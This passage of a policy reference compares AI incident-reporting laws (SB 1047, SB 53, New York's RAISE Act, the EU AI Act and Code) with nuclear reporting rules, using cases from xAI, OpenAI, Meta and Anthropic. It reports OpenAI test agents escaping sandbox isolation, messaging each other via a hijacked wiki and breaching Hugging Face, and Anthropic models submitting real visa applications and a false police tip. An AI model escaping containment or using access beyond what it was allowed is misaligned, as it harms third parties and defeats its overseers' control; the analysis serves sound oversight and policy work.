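xAI kept the promise to publish its prompts for a while, with gaps. The instruction it blamed in July was missing from the public record. But later that month, after the release of Grok 4, xAI handled two further problems more openly. When users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI adjusted the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. Willison found the change there, including a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

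In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described xAI as releasing its prompts regularly. By the middle of 2026 the updates seemed to have stopped. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, dates the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the prompt repository, also showed no change for six months. xAI may not have edited its prompts in that time, but this would be surprising for a product under active development. Grok has since become a SpaceX product, and Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reported a new version in September. The company may have resumed publishing its prompts after June.

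Even so, xAI has disclosed more than most of its competitors. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only xAI and Anthropic had published their deployed models' system prompts. Outsiders would find it harder to spot an unauthorized edit at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, which had published none.

Published prompts also show only part of how a company steers its chatbot. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other adjustment. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those methods too.

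Outsiders can do little to check the other two promises. xAI's December framework treats the prompt as a safeguard but sets no rule about who may edit it or who must approve a change. It describes real-time monitoring, including alerts based on public comments on X, so the company still relies partly on users to notice problems. Under the framework, xAI "may perform a post-mortem" after a serious event, while a nuclear licensee is required to perform one.

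The framework also lets xAI decide whether to notify law enforcement when it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm. The Future of Life Institute found no information on any commitment by xAI to notify governments of incidents. The company's May 2025 statement did not mention contact with a regulator, though a regulator may have asked for an account privately.

States sued Grok's makers in late 2026 over a different failure. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok generated sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, despite promised safety measures (Puri, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, November 2026). In a third suit, New Mexico accuses the defendants of ignoring warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). These cases might make internal safety records public, but because they concern images, they may never address who edited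 Grok's prompt in May 2025.

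## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test gained unauthorized internet access and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task largely by itself. California's reporting law for AI developers had taken effect on 1 January, after the earlier cases but before this one. State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach to them.

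### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had detected and stopped the attack itself, and it could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August and revealed that some employees had seen signs of trouble in late May.

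| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training went online and left each other messages, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | An internal OpenAI team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff, whose leaders did not know about the agents' message board |
| 8 July | OpenAI finished its repairs, and agents got online again | Nobody, as far as is known |
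| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected them to the breach | OpenAI |

California disputes part of this account. It sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert came first. Under the nuclear rules, a warning from outside counts as much as an internal alert, as it did when Wiz wrote to Microsoft. If Hugging Face contacted OpenAI before 19 July, the reporting period began earlier than OpenAI's account implies.

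OpenAI did tell some authorities. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office, but did not say when. Whether EU law required that notification is debatable. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

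Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not set a date for it. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions by saying the company was still investigating.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study how its models had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they had agreed to limit their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They had also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

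Those 18 days leave out the late-May observation and the alert of 19 July, the two events that matter most for a duty to report. The period includes the security incident of 5 July, but the researchers had agreed not to judge how OpenAI handled it. The researchers could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether the company should have acted sooner.

OpenAI had no known obligation to give outsiders access, and it said in July that the researchers would publish the terms of their work. It had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion, so it made some sense for METR and Redwood to concentrate on the models. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, and no outsider was assigned to judge the company's decisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good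 job" but had said almost nothing about "OpenAI's organizational failures".

A nuclear licensee could not have negotiated such limits, because its written report must cover most of what METR and Redwood agreed to leave out.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

The state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED had given two reasons for this in July: a reportable event, which the law calls a critical safety incident, must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

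The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is fair, and the nuclear rules likewise don't require plants to report every intrusion into their office email. But it doesn't fit this event well, because Hugging Face's breach began when a developer lost control of its own models. That danger is specific to AI, and the office's reply doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary security incident such as a stolen laptop.

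The exclusion for evaluations is easier to defend, because developers test models for dangerous behaviour on purpose and might test less if they had to report every alarming result. But that reason no longer holds once a model gets out of the test and into someone else's computers. The nuclear rules apply regardless of what a plant was doing at the time, as with the cavity at Davis-Besse.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, blamed the 2024 veto of his stronger bill. He told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the breach, and Calvin said it could have led to mandatory audits. Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that the 2025 law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna,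 members of Congress who had opposed the earlier bill, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

OpenAI's leaders had also opposed the earlier bill, but the company now sided with those who wanted a stricter law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the company's request in late August. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already similarly concluded that governments needed better rules for sharing information.

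A wider definition alone would have achieved little. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, so a report on the July discovery would have been due in early August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. It would also have gone to the state, not the public. The law could have made a real difference only if the 15 days had started in May.

### The attorney general's allegations

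California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has yet tested the lawsuit's allegations.

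According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI refused to give details of the rest and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

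The number 80 is hard to interpret. Some of the incidents may have been as serious as the breach of Hugging Face, though OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else on that scale. Others may have lasted seconds and affected nobody. A nuclear plant would have had to record even the minor ones internally, and an inspector could have read the records without a subpoena.

### Isolation as the safeguard

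The safeguard in this case was the test environment's isolation from the internet. OpenAI's first disclosure called the environment "highly isolated", and the state's complaint says the company had earlier assured the public that it tested models in secure surroundings under constant oversight. OpenAI's conduct is stronger evidence that it relied on this isolation. The test measured how well models could hack, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work, which a company does only if it trusts the isolation.

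The isolation failed completely, and more than once, and there was no working backup. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack on its own systems, but a developer can hardly count the victim's defences as its own safeguards.

OpenAI would therefore have had to call a regulator within eight hours of the alert on 19 July, or within eight hours of making the connection on 20 July if it needed that long to judge how serious the matter was. This verdict is firmer than the one on Llama because the danger was clearly great enough to report. OpenAI might have had only one hour, because its agents had also gained administrator access to part of its own research network. The cyber rule's shortest deadline would apply if that network counts as a protected system.

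OpenAI did rather well if the count starts on 19 July. It went public two days later, and its technical report appeared about three weeks before 17 September, when a written nuclear report would have been due. The technical report also covered much of what a nuclear licensee must explain, including causes, dates and corrective actions. This assessment depends on whether 19 July is the right day to start counting.

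### Were the May signs enough?

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents online in training runs where the company had not allowed internet access. Nobody raised the alarm, which is understandable because a stray connection looks like an ordinary bug in a large research organisation. The agents were in training, not in the hacking test, and there is no public evidence that the team knew of any effect outside the company. The nuclear rules exempt many faults that look as isolated as this one did.

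But the tests shared infrastructure, so one gap could affect many of them. OpenAI had also set the limit itself, and under the five questions a safeguard that falls below its owner's limit is in a serious condition. The May signs alone would probably have required a call by about 1 June, nearly six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. A reader who thinks isolation mattered less during ordinary training could argue that a written report by the end of July would have been enough.

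OpenAI's best defence would be that it had not yet discovered the problem in the regulatory sense. It says the wider implications "were not yet understood" at the time of the July repairs, and that the leaders of that response did not know of the message board. The NRC's example of the technician weakens this defence, because the team that saw the agents online in May was in much the same position as the technician. OpenAI could still have claimed time to evaluate an unclear fault, but there is no sign that it evaluated this one in May. The company now says some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

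By 5 July there was less doubt. OpenAI had a formal security incident, had found exposed credentials and was rebuilding a service that agents had knocked out. A call that day would have come six days before the break-in.

### What an early report could have changed

A report in May might have helped OpenAI itself most. To write one, somebody would have had to find out how the agents got online, whether other tests had the same weakness and who was going to fix it. The people who handled the July outage would then have had a document linking it to the agents' behaviour. Instead they repaired the service and let the tests resume, and agents were online again by the day the repairs were finished.

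A regulator with the May report on file could also have helped after the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken in. A regulator who knew that OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet would have had an obvious reason to call OpenAI. The agents were still moving through OpenAI's own network, and the company did not find them until 19 July. A call on the 16th might have led it to find them three days sooner.

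It is less certain that a report would have prevented the breach. The rules require a licensee to report, but a report does not stop a test. A regulator with few AI specialists might have filed it without acting. OpenAI might also have made the same partial repair in June that it made in July, and the agents might have found another way out.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that monitoring would have done more. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be somewhat flattering, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after the breach, knowing what had happened. Still, in a written report in May, OpenAI would have had to state what other protection remained. Admitting that nobody was monitoring these tests might have embarrassed the company into switching the monitors on.

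OpenAI took corrective action in August. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limit is far stricter than an eight-hour deadline for telling a regulator, although only OpenAI can check whether its staff comply.

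### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had also taken actions nobody had asked for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) described two of the episodes. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

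In the second incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

A written report seems about right for both episodes, neither of which resembles a break-in. A model had crossed a boundary the company had set, but there is little sign that it could have done much damage. The police tip is more worrying, because officers who believe a false report may go to a stranger's door. If that makes it a safety matter, Anthropic's decision to notify the police would by itself have required a call to the regulator within four hours.

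If Anthropic noticed the first visa forms in May, it had three months to prevent the ones in August and failed. If it did not notice them, its tests were reaching a live government website without its knowledge. A written report would have had to specify whether Anthropic failed to detect the problem or detected it and failed to correct it.

### The gap before discovery

A deadline that runs from discovery excludes any time before discovery. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and the company disclosed the breach of Hugging Face 56 days later. If discovery came with the alert of 19 July, only the last two of those days count. In the case of the police tip, about two months passed before Anthropic noticed, and only the delay between late September and early October counts. That delay would have exceeded an eight-hour deadline but might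 have fallen within California's 15-day limit.

Suppose two developers suffer the same lapse on 1 July, and each must report it within eight hours of discovering it. One monitors its tests closely, notices the lapse at noon and must report it by 8 p.m. The other has no monitoring and learns of the lapse on 1 October, when a stranger complains. If it reports the lapse that afternoon, it has complied as fully as the first company, despite spending nothing on monitoring and facing no questions about the lapse for three months. A third developer that never discovers the lapse would not have to report it.

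A company that looks hard for containment failures and discloses them will appear less safe than one that doesn't. In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that the others' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. By September, Meta had disclosed an escape too.

Nuclear regulation limits this problem by using resident inspectors, scheduling tests and backdating faults found by a late test. An AI rule could similarly start the reporting deadline from the date a reasonable check would have found the lapse. That date would be late May or early July for OpenAI, and probably some time in July for Anthropic's police tip. The drawback is that almost any failure looks detectable in hindsight. A more modest rule would still start the deadline at discovery, but require companies to monitor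 risky tests and to state in every report both when the lapse began and when they noticed it.

Reports from outsiders would also help, because outsiders have often noticed incidents first. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Independent researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software repository, in May. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

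Official reports did not always follow, even after outsiders had raised the alarm. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki either, but The Next Web quoted the Commission as confirming that OpenAI had reported it, while refusing to say when. Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October.

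## How AI reporting laws would treat the same lapses

California's reporting law did not apply to the Hugging Face breach, mainly because it covers few events that have not killed or injured anyone. An earlier California bill and the first version of New York's law would have covered failed safeguards before anyone was hurt, much as the nuclear rules do, but neither took effect in that form. The European Union (EU) has a binding reporting duty that generally depends on harm, and a voluntary code that goes further.

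| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 72 hours | No, but the risk of great harm must have risen |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced before it took effect | 72 hours | No, but the risk of great harm must have risen |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer |
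| RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Not for a serious cybersecurity breach |

### SB 1047 and failed controls

SB 1047 was the stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

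- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, leaks or gains unauthorized access to model weights, or the weights escape
- technical or administrative controls critically fail, including controls on who can modify a model
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

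Of the AI bills described here, SB 1047 came closest to the nuclear rule on seriously degraded barriers, with its clause on failed controls. The clause would have covered procedures as well as software, so it could have applied to a bypassed review like xAI's and to the failed isolation of OpenAI's tests. But a nuclear licensee only has to judge the state of the barrier, while a developer under SB 1047 would also have had to judge whether the failure demonstrably made a disaster more likely. A company could often have argued that it did not, because its other safeguards were still working.

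The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The second test would have made it harder to delay a report by never finishing an evaluation. For example, the OpenAI team that saw agents online in late May 2026 had relevant facts but did not recognise their importance. Those facts alone might not have supported a belief that disaster had become more likely. The case for a report was much stronger by 5 July, when OpenAI had an outage and exposed credentials to explain.

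Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was its scope. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, and that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of those models. He did not object to incident reporting in the passages of his veto message that the legislature later reprinted.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

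A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

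Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it covers fewer near misses than it seems to. Suppose a thief copies a leading model's weights and announces an attack for the next day. Until someone is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident, so the developer has no duty under this law to warn anybody. The deadline is useful only when an incident has already hurt people and may hurt more, or when a model has deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

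Reports under SB 53 can also be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to describe the cause, corrective actions or any earlier similar events. In a licensee event report, those parts would have revealed the most about Grok and the leaked credentials.

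The public would not see the reports either. The law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will publish only anonymised totals and summaries each year, starting in January 2027. By contrast, the NRC publishes most of the notices it receives by telephone.

SB 53 has two other provisions that might have brought the OpenAI breach to the state's attention. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but these summaries need not mention particular failures. Developers must also follow their own published frameworks, which have to explain how they protect unreleased weights. A company could therefore break the law through poor security without having an incident to report, though outsiders often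 cannot tell whether a company has followed its framework. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports.

### The edit of 5 September 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required reports of some incidents that harmed nobody. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes the bill as of 8 July. Developers would have had to report any unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have had to report loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and deception even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The reporting deadline was already 15 days.

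San Francisco Public Press, a local news site, describes the July draft as covering thefts that could lead to safety risks. The 8 July text was broader because it did not set that condition for the theft of model weights.

The legislature rewrote the definitions on 5 September. The theft of weights was now reportable only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, and a loss of control was no longer reportable if it only damaged property. In its analysis of the new text, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the rewrite among changes made "to address opposition concerns", and described it as limiting some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

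It is unclear who asked for the change. Erik Mebust, communications director for the bill's author, Scott Wiener, told San Francisco Public Press that the September changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry association. Wiener's staff told the site they could not say who had made individual edits. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day.

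If the law had applied to the companies at the time, the edit would have removed two of the five main cases in this reference from the law's reporting requirement. Under the July text, Meta would have had to report the Llama leak because people had obtained the weights without permission. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach because it had lost control of its agents and they had broken into another company's systems. The July text would not have covered the other three cases either. OpenAI's forum intruder is not known to have reached any weights, Microsoft's link is not known to have let anyone alter a model, and changing Grok's system prompt does not change its weights.

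The July draft was still narrower than the nuclear rules because it covered theft and loss of control, but not the discovery that a safeguard had stopped working. When Lasso found tokens that would have let it alter Meta's Llama 2, nobody had tampered with the model, so the July draft would probably not have required a report. SB 1047's clause on failed controls, however, closely fits that discovery.

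### Should a report have to wait for harm?

A harm condition makes the duty to report clear, because a company usually knows whether someone has died, while engineers can argue for weeks about whether a safeguard is seriously degraded. This clarity matters more when a violation can cost up to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that such a fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. They did not defend the harm condition itself in their joint letter, but the bill already contained it by then.

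The letter did ask for a "brightline threshold" in the bill's whistleblower rules, because researchers try new things and may disagree about what counts as a risk. One could make the same argument about incident reports, since a vague definition of an incident could lead companies to report every odd result or to discourage staff from recording odd results.

The July text was also broad enough that it could have produced trivial reports. It covered all of a large developer's foundation models, including small and obsolete ones. An employee who opened an old model's files without permission might have caused a reportable incident. If the state received hundreds of such reports, it could miss an important one. Nuclear operators gave a similar warning in 1999.

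A third argument for a harm condition is security, because it limits how many unrepaired weaknesses are reported to the state. The trade associations warned that, without "ironclad safeguards", information sent to the state could reach criminals or foreign governments. They were objecting to the summaries about internal use, but reports of unrepaired weaknesses would be at least as attractive to a spy.

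Critics of the condition object most strongly to how it applies to stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag", because it makes the whole model insecure and "that's what causes the injuries".

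Their argument is strong because reporting is most useful between a theft and its consequences, when police can look for the thief and defenders can prepare for what the model can do. If the law requires a report only after an injury, that time is lost. It may also never be possible to show that the theft led to an injury. A thief can run the model on private computers, and a victim of fraud or poisoning may not know that a stolen model was involved. The developer would have to learn of the injury and connect it to the theft before it had a duty to report.

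The arguments for a harm condition justify some threshold, but not this one. The legislature could have required reports only for unpublished weights of models above the compute threshold, which would have excluded trivial cases and still covered serious thefts. Reports to the state were already confidential, and SB 53 lets developers amend a report later, which partly answers the concern about missing facts. The case for a harm condition is stronger for loss of control, where minor misbehaviour is common and a company could face many borderline decisions. Even there, an intrusion into another company is clear enough to report.

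The condition also limits what the state can learn, because a law that collects reports mainly after deaths and injuries will generate little evidence if it succeeds in preventing them. Woodside described transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy", meant to show lawmakers which harms are real before they write stricter rules. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, and concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

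### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It defined reportable incidents much as SB 1047 did. Stolen or escaped weights, models acting autonomously, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use each counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Bill Richling, a spokesman for the act's author, Andrew Gounardes, told San Francisco Public Press that this "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident.

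When the California committee compared the two states' reporting rules in September 2025, California had just added its harm condition. The committee still described the states' definitions as similar and treated the deadline as the main difference, which was no longer accurate. A developer would have had three days to report a dangerous theft of model weights under New York's text, but might never have had to report it under California's.

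Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The amendments brought the act, including its definition of a critical safety incident, close to SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline. From January 2027, developers will therefore have to report faster in New York than in California, but about largely the same events. Companies had a reasonable concern about conflicting state definitions, and the amendments resolved it by adopting California's narrower definition.

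Illinois is the third state with a framework of this kind, and Ziosi says SB 53 inspired it. If Illinois uses California's definition of an incident, its law would treat each of the five cases as California's does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

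- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than California's because it includes property and fundamental rights. But it still requires a consequence beyond the failed safeguard, so it would not cover an exposed link that nobody had used.

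The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the act. Companies that sign it agree to make a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. Under the code, cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

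The act's definition does not mention model weights, so a company could argue that a theft of weights without consequences is not a serious incident. A company that has signed the code would find that difficult to argue, because the code gives it less time to report stolen weights than to report a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if reports are meant to prevent harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act, but it has not accepted the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights.

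The code also requires a fuller account than SB 53 does. Companies must describe the chain of events, the harm, their response and the root cause, as far as they know them, along with any related pattern of near misses. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A nuclear licensee also has 60 days, but they start when the event is discovered, so a slow repair does not delay the report.

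### The five cases under each law

Four of the five cases happened before SB 53 took effect, and several involved models it would not have covered. The table below therefore assumes that each law was in force and that the model was large enough to be covered.

| Lapse | SB 1047, and RAISE as first passed | SB 53, text of 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE as amended | EU Code of Practice |
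|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama leak, 2023 | Yes for a dangerous model; doubtful for Llama | Yes, within 15 days | No | Probably, within 5 days |
| OpenAI forum breach, 2023 | Probably not | No | No | Probably not |
| Microsoft's storage link, 2023 | Probably, because strangers could alter the models | No, unless someone did alter one | No | No, unless someone exploited it |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Arguable | No | No | Only if the replies led to a listed harm |
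| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Yes, within 72 hours | Probably, within 15 days | No | Yes, within 5 days, if the code covers unreleased models |

Llama was far below every threshold. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that a model learns from. The largest Llama had about 65 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 180 times below California's threshold and 18 times below the EU's. Meta would have had no duty to report the leak even under SB 1047. The July text of SB 53 might have covered the same leak if it happened today, because that version included every model from any developer that had trained at least one very large model.

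OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used for GPT-4, its leading model at the time of the forum breach, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would be above the EU threshold and below California's. The difference has little effect on the outcome, because none of these laws treats theft of a model's design as equivalent to theft of its weights. They also have no counterpart to the nuclear cyber rule's clause on intelligence gathering.

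SB 53 would not have covered Microsoft's image-recognition models, whatever their size, because it applies only to models designed for general use and these had a single purpose. A law about dangerous models may reasonably leave them out, but the same kind of link could expose a general-purpose model.

xAI's case does not depend on a threshold. San Francisco Public Press listed xAI among five Bay Area companies large enough for SB 53 to cover. The obstacle is that the law protects weights and ignores system prompts. SB 1047's clause on administrative controls would have fitted the bypassed review, but xAI could have replied that posts about South Africa did not make mass casualties more likely. A regulator could have pointed to the more dangerous edits that the same access might have allowed, but "demonstrably" is a hard standard to meet with a hypothetical edit.

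In the Hugging Face case, only SB 53's clause on deception might have applied without an injury. The clause excludes tests, but the late-May episode happened in training, so the exclusion would not have covered it. OpenAI would have had to report the episode if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls and, by doing so, shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Going online without permission and leaving messages for other agents does not clearly meet either condition.

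Under the code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report if its five days began when it linked its agents to the breach. The main uncertainty is whether the duty covers a model the company has never put on the market, and lawyers disagree about this. The Commission also could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

### California's response in autumn 2026

SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the department to review what counts as a critical safety incident.

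Newsom started that review himself on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. One change would extend the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The order binds state agencies but imposes no duties on AI companies. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models.

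The order also raised the question of whether large developers should have independent verification organisations stationed in their laboratories for periodic audits. These would be the closest AI counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors, and they could find failures that a company had missed or not recognised as serious. Newsom had already signed laws in September to certify such organisations and register AI auditors. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set the application rules, so verification organisations could not have an effect for some time.

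The state published its recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies will have no new duties until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

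A wider definition of loss of control would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach. It would not by itself restore the July 2025 clause on stolen weights, because a person can steal a model without the developer losing control of how it behaves. If legislators change only the definition of loss of control, developers will still not have to report a leak of a leading model's weights until it hurts someone.

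### The federal guidance of October 2026

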